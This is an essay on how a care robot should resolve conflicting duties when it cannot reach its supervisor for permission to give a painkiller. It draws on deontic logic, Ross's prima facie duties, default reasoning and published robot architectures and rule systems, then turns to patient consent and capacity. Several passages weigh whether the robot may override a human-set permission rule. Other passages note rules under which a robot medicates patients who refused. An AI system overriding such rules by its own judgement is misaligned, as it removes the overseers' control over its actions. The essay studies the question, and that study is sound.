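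The principle itself is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collapse of Conflicts into Impossible Obligations* mentions the example of a debtor who can't pay but arguably still ought to. The more modest claim that nobody has a duty to do what is logically impossible is harder to dispute. But it wouldn't release Rob even from the duty to obtain permission, because getting an answer over a dead connection is physically impossible, not logically impossible.

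Whether the duties conflict also depends on what "can" means. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a logic in which an agent "sees to it that" something is true only if its action guarantees it, whatever else happens. In this sense Rob can see to it that no patient gets a dose without permission, but not that the supervisor says yes, even over a perfect connection. If "can" means "can guarantee", then "ought implies can" always cancels the duty to obtain permission, and Scheutz and Malle's last step would also cancel the ban on giving a dose without it. It would be better to give the robot a duty to try to reach the supervisor, which it can meet whether or not anyone answers.

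### Whether pain creates a duty to give this drug

Under the pain rule, the robot responds to pain directly with medicine. But in the story, Rob's stated duty is to keep the patient's pain as low as possible, and Rob first offers a more comfortable position.

Deriving a duty to give a drug from a duty to relieve pain requires a further principle. Scheutz and Malle use a suitable one elsewhere in their paper: □(A → B) → (OA → OB), where □ means "necessarily". If doing A necessarily involves doing B, and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory too. So the duty to relieve pain becomes a duty to give the medicine only if nothing else would relieve the pain. That may well be true in the story, since a pillow is unlikely to relieve excruciating pain. But Rob never finds out, because the patient asks for medication instead of trying the new position.

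The robot's duty may be only to relieve pain by permitted means, even if nothing but the drug would work. Many human carers' duties have this limit. An aide who isn't allowed to give injections should comfort a patient in pain and call someone who is allowed, but has no duty to inject, even if nothing else will help. If the robot's duty has the same limit, line 6 doesn't follow. A robot that has tried every permitted comfort and keeps calling for help has then done all it owes the patient, even though the patient is still in pain.

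This reading could excuse almost anything. If every duty of care stops where the permission rules begin, even a foolish permission rule can never conflict with care. Suppose a company forbade its robot to enter the bathroom without permission, and the patient was drowning in the bath. On this reading, the robot would only have to attempt a rescue by permitted means, which nobody would accept.

The two cases differ in where the duties come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes role-related duties, which come with a job or position, from general duties, which every moral agent has. Rob's duties to minimise pain and to consult both come with the job, and presumably the same people assigned them, so it is reasonable to read one as limiting the other. The duty to save a drowning person is general, so a job description can't easily limit it. Relieving ordinary aches is probably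 a role-related duty, but relieving agony that may last for hours is closer to the duty to save a drowning person.

### Two ways to write the permission rule

Under the ban, a robot that has no permission to give medication must not give it. This can be written ¬permission → O¬give, where O means "it is obligatory that", and the duty follows from the fact that permission is missing. A similar-sounding rule requires the robot to see to it that it gives medication only with permission. That rule is O(give → permission), in which the whole conditional is the duty.

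Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, compare these two forms and prefer the one used in the ban, because a fact can trigger it. Under the "only with permission" rule, Rob's lack of permission doesn't by itself produce a duty to refrain. This is a drawback in a rule meant to produce instructions, but it also seems to remove Rob's conflict, because line 5 no longer follows.

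This solution only moves the conflict if the pain rule stays the same. The robot still ought to give the medicine, and it ought to give it only with permission, so it follows in standard deontic logic that it ought to have permission. It can't get permission while the connection is down, so it has a duty it can't meet.

Rewriting the pain rule in the same form, as O(pain → give), makes the two rules consistent even on the bad morning. Together they imply O¬(pain ∧ ¬permission), which means that the patient ought never to be in pain while the robot has no permission. That demand is sensible, but Rob can do little to meet it at the bedside. It falls mainly on whoever arranges the supervision, and they may have failed to meet it long before the patient woke up, for instance by relying on a single wireless connection.

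Once it is settled that no permission is coming, both versions of the permission rule require the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cautious principle of inference under which a condition triggers its duty only once nobody can change the condition. While Rob can still try again, it can comply with "only with permission" either by getting permission and giving the medicine or by not giving it. If the connection is down for the morning, Rob can comply only by not giving the medicine.

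An experiment by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas points to a weakness in such rules. Their simulated drone carries hazardous material to a hospital and may fly over a children's playground only if it visits a checkpoint, where its cargo is inspected. They compared two policies that complied with this rule, one that avoided the playground and one that visited the checkpoint. They chose the first, which involved no inspection, because its expected utility was just under 120, while the second scored less than 40 because the drone couldn't change its behaviour after the visit. A medicine robot could likewise comply fully with "only with permission" by never giving any medicine and never calling anyone, so it needs a separate rule that requires it to ask.

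### Duties that can give way

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other only if both state what the robot ought to do all things considered. Scheutz and Malle first define a dilemma in that strict sense, but later use a looser, practical sense in which an apparent conflict between moral requirements is enough. Rob certainly faces a dilemma in the looser sense.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in the 1930s that ordinary duties are prima facie, meaning that each counts for or against an act but can give way to a weightier one. What an agent ought to do all things considered depends on the relative weight of these duties in the particular case. On this view, Rob has one prima facie duty to give the medication and another to withhold it. These duties do not contradict each other, because the consistency principle applies only to what Rob ought to do all things considered.

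Which duty matters more depends on the facts. In the story the pain is excruciating, the drug is harmless, the patient has asked for it and the robot has called repeatedly, so relieving the pain seems much more important than following the permission rule. If the patient had a mild headache, an hour's wait would do little harm and the robot should follow the rule. For the cancer patient who begs for more morphine, the duty not to cause an overdose is another reason to follow it. Ross did not think a fixed ranking of duties could replace such judgement. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but not if the harm is slight and the promise important. His view seems right about people, but it is awkward for designers because a ranking would be much easier to program.

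A duty that is overridden can still leave an obligation behind. In Ross's example, someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise to help a person in need has done nothing wrong, but should make it up in some way to the person they promised. Similarly, Rob owes the supervisor a prompt report if it gives the tablet, and owes the patient an explanation and whatever other comfort it can offer if it doesn't. The note that Scheutz and Malle want Rob to keep makes more sense on this view than in their own argument, where the duty has lapsed and there is no breach to account for.

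A human carer in Rob's place might feel bad about either choice, and some philosophers take such feelings as evidence of a true dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample about an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. The medic will intensely regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. The carer's distress could be regret of the same kind, so it doesn't show that both choices are wrong.

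Ross's account doesn't say who should weigh the duties. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson recommend keeping humans in the loop where people don't agree on the ethics. This is good advice in general, but Rob's supervisor can't be reached, so either somebody has to weigh the duties beforehand or the robot has to do it at the bedside.

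### Default rules with priorities

A default is a rule that holds unless something defeats it, as penguins defeat the rule that birds fly. The philosopher John Horty uses defaults to model reasons for action in the article *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and a later book of the same name. For Rob, a lack of permission would normally be a reason not to give the medicine, and pain a reason to give it. When both apply, the robot follows the one with the higher priority. Other defaults can set these priorities. For example, pain might outrank permission for paracetamol within the daily limit, but the reverse might hold for morphine.

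If nobody has set a priority, neither default overrides the other. Horty develops two logics for such conflicts. In the first, the robot ought to give the medication and also ought to refrain, though it has no duty to do both at once. In the second, it only ought to do one or the other. The second answer helps a rescuer who can save just one of two drowning people, because it rules out saving neither, but it doesn't help Rob, because anything Rob does satisfies "give or do not give".

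Some defeaters outweigh a reason, while others, called undercutting defeaters, stop it from counting at all. If Rob learns that its camera misreads this patient's face, the expression is no longer evidence of pain. The ban could have an undercutting defeater too, if it forbade giving medicine without permission unless the supervisor can't be reached and the drug is on a list that a clinician approved in advance. The ban then wouldn't apply to Rob's case if the painkiller was on the list.

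Horty also discusses exclusionary reasons, which are reasons to disregard certain other reasons. A juror has one when the judge rules that the jury must ignore a piece of evidence. The permission rule looks much like this, since its purpose is largely to stop the robot from acting on its own view of what the patient needs or whether the drug is safe. If so, neither worse pain nor greater confidence that the tablet is harmless can outweigh the rule, because the robot is not supposed to rely on those judgements. This is a better argument for refraining than anything in the seven lines, and Ross's weighing doesn't account for it. But the argument depends on there being somebody else to make the decision. A juror can ignore the evidence because the court has procedures for deciding what counts, whereas Rob would be leaving the decision to someone who doesn't know that one is needed.

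### What to do once a duty has failed

A contrary-to-duty obligation states what an agent ought to do once it has broken another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples, such as apologising to a friend you have hurt. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a medicine cabinet. The agent ought to ensure that the cabinet is full. If it isn't full, the agent ought to ensure that an order is placed next. They write the general form as:

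⊗[α s-stit: A] ∧ ¬A ⟹ ⊗[α s-stit: ○B]

Here α is the agent, ⊗[α s-stit: A] means that α ought to follow a strategy that ensures A, and ○ means "next". In the example, A is the full cabinet and B is the order.

Standard deontic logic handles such duties badly. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main example, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday. You ought to keep the promise, and if you do, you ought not to apologise on Saturday. If you break it, you ought to apologise. You then break the promise. This makes sense in English, but the obvious translation into standard deontic logic gives you both a duty to apologise and a duty not to. Furbach and colleagues discuss three translations of a similar puzzle about theft and punishment. One is inconsistent, and each of the others contains a rule that already follows from the rest. Keeping track of time helps, as in the cabinet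 example, where the order comes after the failure to keep the cabinet full.

Rob's rules need something like the order for the cabinet. If the robot has failed to get permission, it could have a duty to try a second contact, make the patient more comfortable and keep watch. If it has given the medicine without permission, it could have a duty to record the dose and report it as soon as the connection returns. These duties don't settle whether the robot should give the medicine, but they cover what it should do next in either case.

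The ban is close to a contrary-to-duty obligation. The robot's first duty is to obtain permission, and the ban governs what it does if it hasn't. This is another reason to reject the last step of Scheutz and Malle's escape, because excusing the robot from obtaining permission doesn't cancel an instruction written for a robot without permission.

Duties that apply when another duty is broken carry a risk of their own. In a 1984 example from the philosopher James Forrester, Smith should not kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. In some logics, this and the fact that Smith will kill Jones together imply that he ought to kill Jones gently, even though he could still refrain from killing him. Similarly, a designer might tell Rob to give the smallest useful dose if it gives medicine without permission. Rob must not conclude that it has a duty to give a small dose just because it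 predicts that it will break the ban. The instruction should take effect only when it is too late to prevent the breach.

### A true dilemma or a badly written rule

A dilemma in the strict sense requires two conflicting duties, neither of which overrides the other. Rob faces one only if the ban has no exceptions, pain creates a duty to give this particular drug, and neither duty outweighs the other. Scheutz and Malle's formulas describe the case this way, but they also imply a dilemma when a supervisor refuses permission.

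The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, because breaking them causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. If two of these requirements conflicted, they could produce a true dilemma. Leaving a person in agony might break one, but giving a harmless painkiller without phoning for permission seems very unlikely to break another.

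The morphine case is closer to a true dilemma. The duty to protect the patient counts both against giving the dose, which could stop their breathing, and against leaving them in terrible pain, so ranking that duty above others doesn't settle what to do. But much of the difficulty is that the robot doesn't know how much morphine this patient can safely take. There may still be a right choice even if the robot can't identify it, and a doctor with the dose record might be able to do so quickly.

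On the other readings, the problem is a badly written rule. If Rob's duty is to relieve pain by permitted means, it must not give medication without permission, and its rules should specify what it does for the patient in the meantime. If its rules are defaults, somebody has to set the priority between them. The philosopher Alan Donagan held that apparent exceptions to moral rules are unstated conditions already contained in the rules. A good nurse can often work out such a condition on the spot. If Rob does the same, it is deciding for itself when it needs permission, so the people who wrote the ban need to write the condition down.

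## How robots are programmed to handle conflicting duties

Roboticists can write exceptions and priorities into a robot's software by giving each duty a score, setting a penalty for breaking a rule, or listing the rule's exceptions. Most of their programs deal with a patient who refuses a medicine, whereas Rob's patient is asking for one. Most also make notifying a human the last step, so the robot has no further instructions if nobody answers.

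### Overriding a forbidden act

Scheutz and Malle followed their story about Rob with a first step towards a solution. They modified DIARC, their own software architecture for robots. One of its components, the Action Manager, carries out scripts, which are sequences of actions that lead to a goal. In the modified version, each script comes with a list of forbidden acts, and the list can change with the context. The Action Manager works through each action in the script as follows:

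1. It checks whether the action is on the list. If not, it performs the action.
2. If the action is forbidden, it looks for a permitted alternative. This may include asking the robot's task planner for a completely new plan.
3. If it finds no alternative, it asks a separate program, the moral reasoner, whether to override the ban, for example because leaving the act undone would be morally worse.
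4. If the moral reasoner recommends an override, the robot performs the act. Otherwise the script fails.

Throughout, the Action Manager records what the robot does, when it looks for alternatives and when the moral reasoner proposes an override. The robot can later use this record to justify its actions.

In Rob's case, the goal of the script is to relieve the patient's pain, and giving the medicine is on the list of forbidden actions because Rob has no permission. The Action Manager looks for an alternative, such as a change of position. The patient has already passed over that offer, so if the planner finds nothing else, the decision goes to the moral reasoner. Scheutz and Malle don't specify how the moral reasoner should decide, and they treat it as optional. Without it, the script fails, and they don't specify what the robot should then do for the patient.

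Some of the details are sensible. An override leaves the act on the forbidden list, so a decision to break the ban at seven o'clock doesn't carry over to the next tablet at nine. The Action Manager also tracks what should be true before and after each action. If a designer specified that a call to the supervisor should be answered, the robot could at least detect a failed call.

A list of forbidden acts is hard to complete. A robot that must not give a tablet might still open the packet and leave it by the patient's hand. Scheutz and Malle therefore also let a designer forbid states, which in this case might be "the patient has taken a medicine that nobody approved". The robot must then work out whether its plan would lead to a forbidden state. This is much harder than checking a list, and the reasoning may never finish if the plan would not lead to one. The robot therefore needs a time limit,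 but Scheutz and Malle did not know how best to set it.

In *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots*, Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015) presented a system that detects some violations, consults an ethical reasoner about dilemmas and keeps records for producing justifications. However, they described it as a first attempt.

### Scoring duties with numbers

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson present a method for deciding between conflicting duties. They start from Ross's view that duties can give way to one another. Ross left the weighing to judgement, but the Andersons try to extract a rule for it from cases in which ethicists agree on the right answer.

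Their robot reminds a patient to take a medicine. If the patient refuses, the robot can accept the refusal, remind the patient again later, or notify an overseer, who is usually a doctor. It has duties to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each option gets a positive score for a duty it satisfies and a negative score for one it violates. In one of the Andersons' examples, the patient refuses a medicine and will come to some harm without it:

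| | Prevent harm | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the overseer | +1 | −1 |
| Do not notify | −1 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | −2 |

Notifying is the right choice here, because preventing the harm matters more. A learning program takes a set of such cases and looks for a general principle that gives the right answer in all of them and is no more specific than it needs to be. For medication reminders, it found that the robot should notify the overseer if at least one of these conditions holds:

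- Notifying scores at least 1 point higher on preventing harm.
- Notifying scores at least 3 points higher on doing good.
- Notifying scores at most 1 point lower on preventing harm, 3 points lower on doing good and 1 point lower on autonomy.

The example meets the first condition. If the medicine were a vitamin, the differences might be 0 for harm, +1 for good and −2 for autonomy. These values meet none of the conditions, so the robot would accept the refusal.

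Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how the Andersons programmed such a principle into Nao, a humanoid robot that can walk to the patient, bring the medicine, talk and email the overseer. The overseer first enters the time of the dose, the most harm and the greatest loss of benefit that missing it could cause, and how long each would take to occur. The robot uses these figures to update its scores as time passes, so it might accept a refusal at nine o'clock but email the overseer at eleven.

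Rob's patient wants the medicine, so respect for autonomy no longer counts against notifying the supervisor, and the principle clearly favours doing so. The robot sends an email over a dead connection and then has no options left. It still scores notifying at +1 for preventing harm, although the email can't prevent any harm because nobody will read it. The correct score would be −1, the same as for doing nothing.

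A designer could adjust the score for the chance *q* that somebody acts on the message. Notifying would then score *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1), or 2*q* − 1, on preventing harm, and its advantage over doing nothing would be 2*q*. In the example of the patient who refuses, that advantage falls below the required 1 point when *q* is less than one half, so the robot would stop notifying anyone. The adjusted score is more accurate, but it leads to worse behaviour unless the robot has something else to do instead.

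The robot could, for instance, give the tablet without permission. This seems to serve all three duties very well, because the drug is harmless, relieves pain and is what the patient wants. None of the duties covers permission, so the robot would have no reason to ask for it even when the supervisor was available. The designer would have to add a duty to ask, and cases that show how much that duty matters. Anderson and Anderson think it unwise to use such machines where ethicists can't agree, and agreement about Rob seems unlikely.

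The Andersons also imagine a more capable robot, ETHEL, that looks after residents in an assisted-living facility. When a resident in distress asks for a nurse, ETHEL finds one and crosses the task off its list. Later that day, another resident twice puts off taking a medicine, and a doctor has warned that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without it. ETHEL finds a nurse, tells her, and goes back to its charger because its battery is low. In a building full of staff, a nurse who hears about a problem can be expected to deal with it. Rob works in a private home, where a sent message is much weaker evidence that help is coming.

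In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019), the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn objects to the method on other grounds. Misselhorn argues that ethicists agree less than experts in other fields do, and that the people affected should have a say. The three principles also leave out dignity and privacy, and the learned rule is the same for every patient. Misselhorn proposes software that learns each patient's priorities by asking them to choose between options in sample situations. That would give Rob a measure of how much this patient minds pain compared with other things. It wouldn't replace the permission rule, which exists partly to catch dangers the patient doesn't know about.

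### Putting a price on breaking a rule

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, let a robot suspend any of its rules, at a price. Their method has four steps:

1. The designer writes each rule in a logic with terms such as "always" and "until", and gives it a weight.
2. The designer describes the robot's world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another.
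3. At every time step, the robot either keeps or suspends each rule. Suspending a rule costs its weight, and each step into the future reduces the cost by 1%.
4. The robot follows the plan with the lowest expected total cost.

They tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a human. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1, not interrupting a conversation 5, avoiding damage to the robot 200, and keeping humans from injury 40,000. In one scenario, broken glass lies on the floor. The human has a one-in-eight chance of walking into the room at each step, so ignoring the glass for even one step has an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot vacuums up the glass because the penalty for damaging itself is only 200.

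In another scenario, the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone. The cost of this plan is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96. The first term is the expected cost of interrupting the call, and the second is the cost of leaving the floor dirty for ever. The total is lower than the cost of vacuuming, so the robot warns the human and never cleans up the glass.

A warning always protects the human in this simulation, but the method doesn't depend on that. A designer could give a call to Rob's supervisor any chance of success. Suppose that each time step lasts ten minutes, that the rule to relieve pain has a weight of 5, and that giving the tablet without permission costs 200 once. If *p* is the chance in each step that the supervisor answers and agrees, the expected cost of waiting for permission is:

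5 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − *p*))

The robot waits if *p* is 2%, when the penalty for waiting is about 168, but gives the tablet if *p* is 1%, when the penalty is about 251. These weights are invented, and Kasenberg and Scheutz's method relies on the designer to set the right ones in advance. At 2%, the average wait is about 50 steps, or more than eight hours of excruciating pain, but doubling the weight of pain would make the robot give the tablet immediately.

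A less obvious fault is that the robot never learns from its failed calls. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume it already knows all the probabilities. If it takes the chance of an answer to be 2% in every step, the calculation comes out the same after ten hours of silence as it did at the start, and the robot goes on waiting. A human carer would have decided much sooner that nobody was going to answer. The robot would need to lower its estimate after each failed call, which requires one of the extensions that Kasenberg and Scheutz leave to future work.

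They also concede that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. With ten-minute steps, pain twelve hours from now would count about half as much as pain now. Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of rules, which is a serious problem for a care robot that needs dozens.

### Rules with exceptions and time limits

Researchers at the universities of York and Southampton want people to settle the conflicts before the robot meets them. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) begins with a decision ladder, a diagram of the stages of a decision. The left side goes up from an alert, through gathering information, to a diagnosis of the situation. At the top, the decision-maker predicts the consequences of each option and compares them with the goals. The right side goes down through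 tasks and procedures to the action.

The robot makes the lower-level decisions, for which a timer or a stored rule is enough. For the highest-level decisions, doctors, carers, patients and other stakeholders agree in advance which goal matters more, and the robot carries out their choice without making a moral choice of its own.

In their example, a care robot tells a patient that it is time for a medicine and the patient refuses. What the robot does next depends on whether the medicine is critical. Insulin is, while a vitamin isn't. The team writes the result as SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Each has a default and an "unless" clause, or defeater. In plain words, the two rules are:

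```
WHEN the patient refuses AND the medicine is critical
THEN administer it and call support within 1 minute
UNLESS the urgency is below medium
THEN administer it and call support within 2 hours

WHEN the patient refuses AND the medicine is not critical
THEN add 1 to the count of refusals
UNLESS the count has reached 10
THEN call support and reset the count
```

Because a refusal triggers the first rule, the robot appears to give critical medicines to patients who have just refused them, which NHS Highland forbids its human carers to do.

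The formal version of that rule also differs from the team's description of it. In the description, the robot waits two hours before acting on a critical medicine of moderate urgency, but the code puts that case under the one-minute limit. The code also treats the two hours as a deadline rather than a waiting period, so the robot could act at once, before the patient has had time to change their mind.

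Neither rule covers what the robot should do if support doesn't respond. The first treats administering the medicine and calling support as a single event, so the code can't represent the robot doing one and failing at the other. Under the second, the robot resets its count of refusals when it calls support. If nobody answers, it won't call again until the patient has refused ten more times. With one offer a day, as the team suggests for a vitamin, that takes ten days.

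Rob's patient hasn't refused anything, so neither rule applies. If a designer extended the rules to any conflict over medicine, the outcome would depend on a single yes-or-no entry. If the painkiller counted as critical and urgent, Rob would give it within a minute, without needing permission, and call the supervisor, who can't be reached. If it wasn't critical, the patient would get no tablet and the count would go up by one. A painkiller for excruciating pain fits neither category well, because missing a dose won't endanger the patient as missing insulin would, but it matters far more than missing a vitamin.

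Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that people will think of every exception. They also leave collecting stakeholders' views for these ladders to future work, so the limits of one minute, two hours and ten refusals are best read as illustrations. The designer could easily fix some of the faults by separating giving the medicine from calling support, and by resetting the count only when somebody answers.

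### Adjusting the robot's character

A care home may want its robot to be more or less willing to bend a rule. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, built a simulated reminder robot that lets users adjust this willingness. The resident puts off a reminder, then acknowledges it but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can remind the resident again, record the missed dose, or report it to a care worker elsewhere, as one of its rules requires.

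The robot may bend that rule if doing so passes two tests. The first compares the situation with stored cases that a care practitioner with more than ten years' experience has judged, and the most similar cases must support bending the rule. The second checks that the act fits the robot's "character", meaning its settings for how much weight to give autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk to take.

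Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robot characters in six cases, which differed in the importance of the medicine and the number of doses already missed. When a missed dose could be fatal, all four robots reported it as soon as the resident broke the first promise. They differed most when the medicine was unimportant and the resident had missed no earlier doses. The robot that put wellbeing first reported the resident after two broken promises. One that valued autonomy and tolerated risk just recorded the missed dose, while a more cautious one kept reminding the resident. Two ethicists rated the behaviour from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher, with the other a 2 for a robot that kept asking.

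This is a working example of the moral reasoner that DIARC lacks. A designer could add Rob's permission rule and stored cases about harmless painkillers, and the software would decide whether to bend the rule. But two patients in the same agony might then get different treatment because their care homes had chosen different settings. Letting each home choose is reasonable for the number of reminders, but much harder to defend for severe pain. Ramanayake and Nallur also give a painkiller as their example of an unimportant medicine. For Rob, importance would have to depend on how much pain the patient is in, not just on the type of drug.

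This simulation contains a resident and a robot but no care worker, and its scores assume that reporting always works. To score a report for wellbeing, the software takes the score for one more missed dose and removes any minus sign. If another missed dose would score −0.6, a report scores +0.6, so reporting counts as a benefit as large as the harm from the missed dose. If nobody receives the report, the score should still be −0.6.

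### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of software around the robot that applies SLEEC rules. One part turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "the patient is asleep". A second part checks these conditions against the rules and works out what the robot must do. A third turns that into tasks, which take priority over whatever the robot had planned. The software checks a rule's "unless" clauses in order and stops at the first one that is false. The last true clause before that point determines what the robot does.

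Their rules are for a robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. They come closer than the York rules to covering failure, because an action can have a deadline and a fallback, written "within ... otherwise". At mealtimes, the robot reminds the patient to eat. If the patient is asleep, it tries to wake them gently within five minutes and alerts a nurse if that fails. But if the patient is in REM sleep, when most dreaming happens, and is also at risk of low blood sugar, the robot just alerts the nurse. It does the same when an exercise causes a physical problem. Neither alert has a deadline or a fallback, so the rules don't cover what the robot should do if the nurse doesn't come.

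The team ran 750 simulated cases with random combinations of conditions, and the software chose the expected action in every one, taking 76 milliseconds on average. This is good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly and quickly, but not that the rules protect patients, because a test program stood in for the robot's senses and actions. When a rule called for a nurse, the test checked that the robot received the order to alert one.

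The team also demonstrated an exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, but that prototype can't yet handle time limits. Four academics who research such rules reviewed the team's rules and suggested changes. The team did not interview nurses or patients, and a nurse would probably have asked what happens when everyone on the ward is busy.

The software checks its rules when a condition changes. If an alert goes unanswered while the patient stays in the same severe pain and nothing else changes, the robot might not send a second one.

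### A rule with a clause for no answer

DIARC and the method of Kasenberg and Scheutz could represent a failed call if the designer described the call properly. In a SLEEC rule, the designer has to add a clause for it. The "within ... otherwise" form isn't quite enough, because the fallback is a single act with no deadline of its own. A designer can get round this by making the waiting time a condition. A pair of rules for Rob might look like this, with invented time limits:

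```
IF the patient asks for a painkiller AND the robot has no permission
   AND the supervisor has not refused
THEN call the supervisor
UNLESS nobody with authority has decided for 5 minutes
  IN WHICH CASE call the supervisor again AND call the second contact
                AND offer other relief
UNLESS nobody with authority has decided for 15 minutes
  IN WHICH CASE follow the stored no-answer instructions
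                AND keep calling

IF the patient asks for a painkiller AND the supervisor has refused permission
THEN explain the refusal AND offer other relief
```

Suppose the patient asks at 7:00. Rob calls the supervisor and gets no answer. At 7:05 the first "unless" clause takes effect, and Rob also tries the second contact. At 7:15 both time conditions are true, so the later clause takes priority and Rob uses its stored instructions. The passing of time counts as a change of condition, so the software checks the rule again even if the patient's pain stays the same. If the supervisor gives permission at 7:20, neither rule applies and Rob can give the tablet.

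The condition is that nobody has decided, rather than that nobody has answered, because a call can be answered without anyone making a decision. It may go to voicemail or to a call-centre operator who has no authority to approve a dose. A supervisor may also pick up, promise to check the record and never ring back.

A refusal needs its own rule. If it were the last "unless" clause in the first rule, it would never take effect, because the software checks that clause only if both time conditions are true, and they are false once the supervisor has decided. With a separate rule, if the supervisor says no at 7:20 and is then silent, the first rule stops applying and Rob doesn't treat the silence at 7:35 as a failed call. The refusal stands until the supervisor changes it.

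A real set of rules would need at least one more rule, for signs of an emergency. It would also need instructions for when the supervisor doesn't answer, which must be stored on the robot because the connection may be down. These could allow one tablet within set limits, or forbid any tablet and list what else Rob should do for the patient. Without these instructions, Rob can follow both rules at 7:15 and still have no option but to keep calling.

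## The patient's consent, and how people judge a robot that disobeys

In the rules sketched for Rob, the patient's request only starts the process, and everything after that depends on the supervisor. But the patient's consent also matters morally and legally in its own right. It might give the robot a reason to hand over the tablet when the supervisor can't be reached, and a lack of consent can be a reason to withhold a medicine that the supervisor has approved.

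### Four combinations of consent and permission

| | Supervisor has given permission | Supervisor has not given permission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient consents | Ordinary help with medicine | The 2014 case |
| Patient does not consent | Forced medication | No agreement from anyone |

The robot can give a dose if the prescription covers it, the supervisor has given permission and the patient consents. Either agreement can still lapse. A patient who nods and then turns away from the tablet has withdrawn consent. If the robot finds an empty packet of cold remedy after the nurse has approved paracetamol, it should call her again, because she didn't know about the packet.

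In the 2014 case, the patient consents, but the robot doesn't have the nurse's permission. If the nurse had answered and refused, the patient's consent wouldn't have counted as the nurse's approval.

If the supervisor approves an antibiotic but a patient with the mental capacity to decide refuses it, the refusal stands. The supervisor's permission lifts a restriction on the robot but gives it no rights over the patient's body. If the patient lacks capacity, someone with authority has to decide in the patient's interests, and even then NHS Highland's carers may not use force.

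The last combination includes some of the clearest cases both for withholding a medicine and for giving one. If a patient with a mild headache refuses a tablet and the supervisor doesn't respond, the robot should withhold the tablet. But suppose a patient with a prescribed adrenaline pen collapses after a bee sting while the connection is down. The patient can't consent and the supervisor can't give permission, yet few people would want the robot to wait if it could use the pen. A robot that records consent only as yes or no would treat this patient the same as the one who refused.

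### Actual, apparent and presumed consent

In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, the legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguishes several kinds of consent that lawyers often group together as "implied". Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) apply the same categories to robots in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*. They also ask whether a robot should postpone an act if the person who should give consent is unavailable, but leave the answer to future research.

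Actual consent is a person's willingness to let something happen. It is express if the patient asks for a painkiller, and inferred if the patient takes the tablet from the robot's gripper and swallows it. The willingness can be grudging. In Simons's example, a host who invites a boring guest out of obligation still consents to the visit. Sarathy and colleagues think that reluctance should matter, even where the law ignores it. If a patient sighs at a large tablet, the robot could at least ask whether a liquid would be easier to swallow.

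Simons holds that willingness counts as consent even if the person never expresses it, but he is uneasy about applying this to medicine. In a textbook example, a surgeon operating on a patient's nose also removes the tonsils, which the patient wanted but forgot to say. Simons warns that accepting such consent would give medical staff less reason to ask. A robot that predicts from past mornings that the patient would like a tablet should therefore still ask.

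Apparent consent exists when someone reasonably but perhaps mistakenly believes that the other person is willing. In an example Simons bases on an American case of 1891, a ship's passenger tells a friend that she doesn't want a vaccination, but she queues and holds out her arm, and the nurse vaccinates her. The nurse isn't liable, although Simons thinks the passenger has still been wronged. A patient with dementia may open their mouth whenever a spoon comes near. A carer who knows this can't reasonably treat the open mouth as agreement, and a robot with the same information shouldn't either.

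With presumed consent, the person hasn't agreed, but there is good reason to think that they would if they could. Simons quotes three conditions from the philosopher Joel Feinberg:

1. The evidence that the person would agree is overwhelmingly strong.
2. There is no time to ask.
3. The act averts a serious loss or harm, and doesn't merely bring a benefit.

The patient with the bee sting meets all three. Rob's patient is awake and asking for the drug, so there is no need to presume consent. A patient with advanced dementia who moans and can't answer questions is a harder case. Almost anyone would want relief, but the robot can't be nearly as sure that this patient would want this drug, and there may be time to ring a relative who is entitled to decide. If the patient refused the same drug last week because it made them sick, the robot can't presume consent.

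The law occasionally treats people as consenting while they object, as when a police officer keeps a driver at the scene of an accident. Sarathy and colleagues call this form of consent rare and controversial and describe it as covering minor acts, but putting a drug into someone's body is not a minor act.

### Mental capacity

A patient's agreement counts only if the patient has the capacity to give it. Sarathy and colleagues note that tort law usually judges capacity by age and mental competence, and treats intoxicated people as lacking it. The Mental Capacity Act, which applies in England and Wales, sets a more precise test: a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain stops them from understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it or communicating a choice. The test applies to one decision at one time, and an unwise choice doesn't prove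 incapacity.

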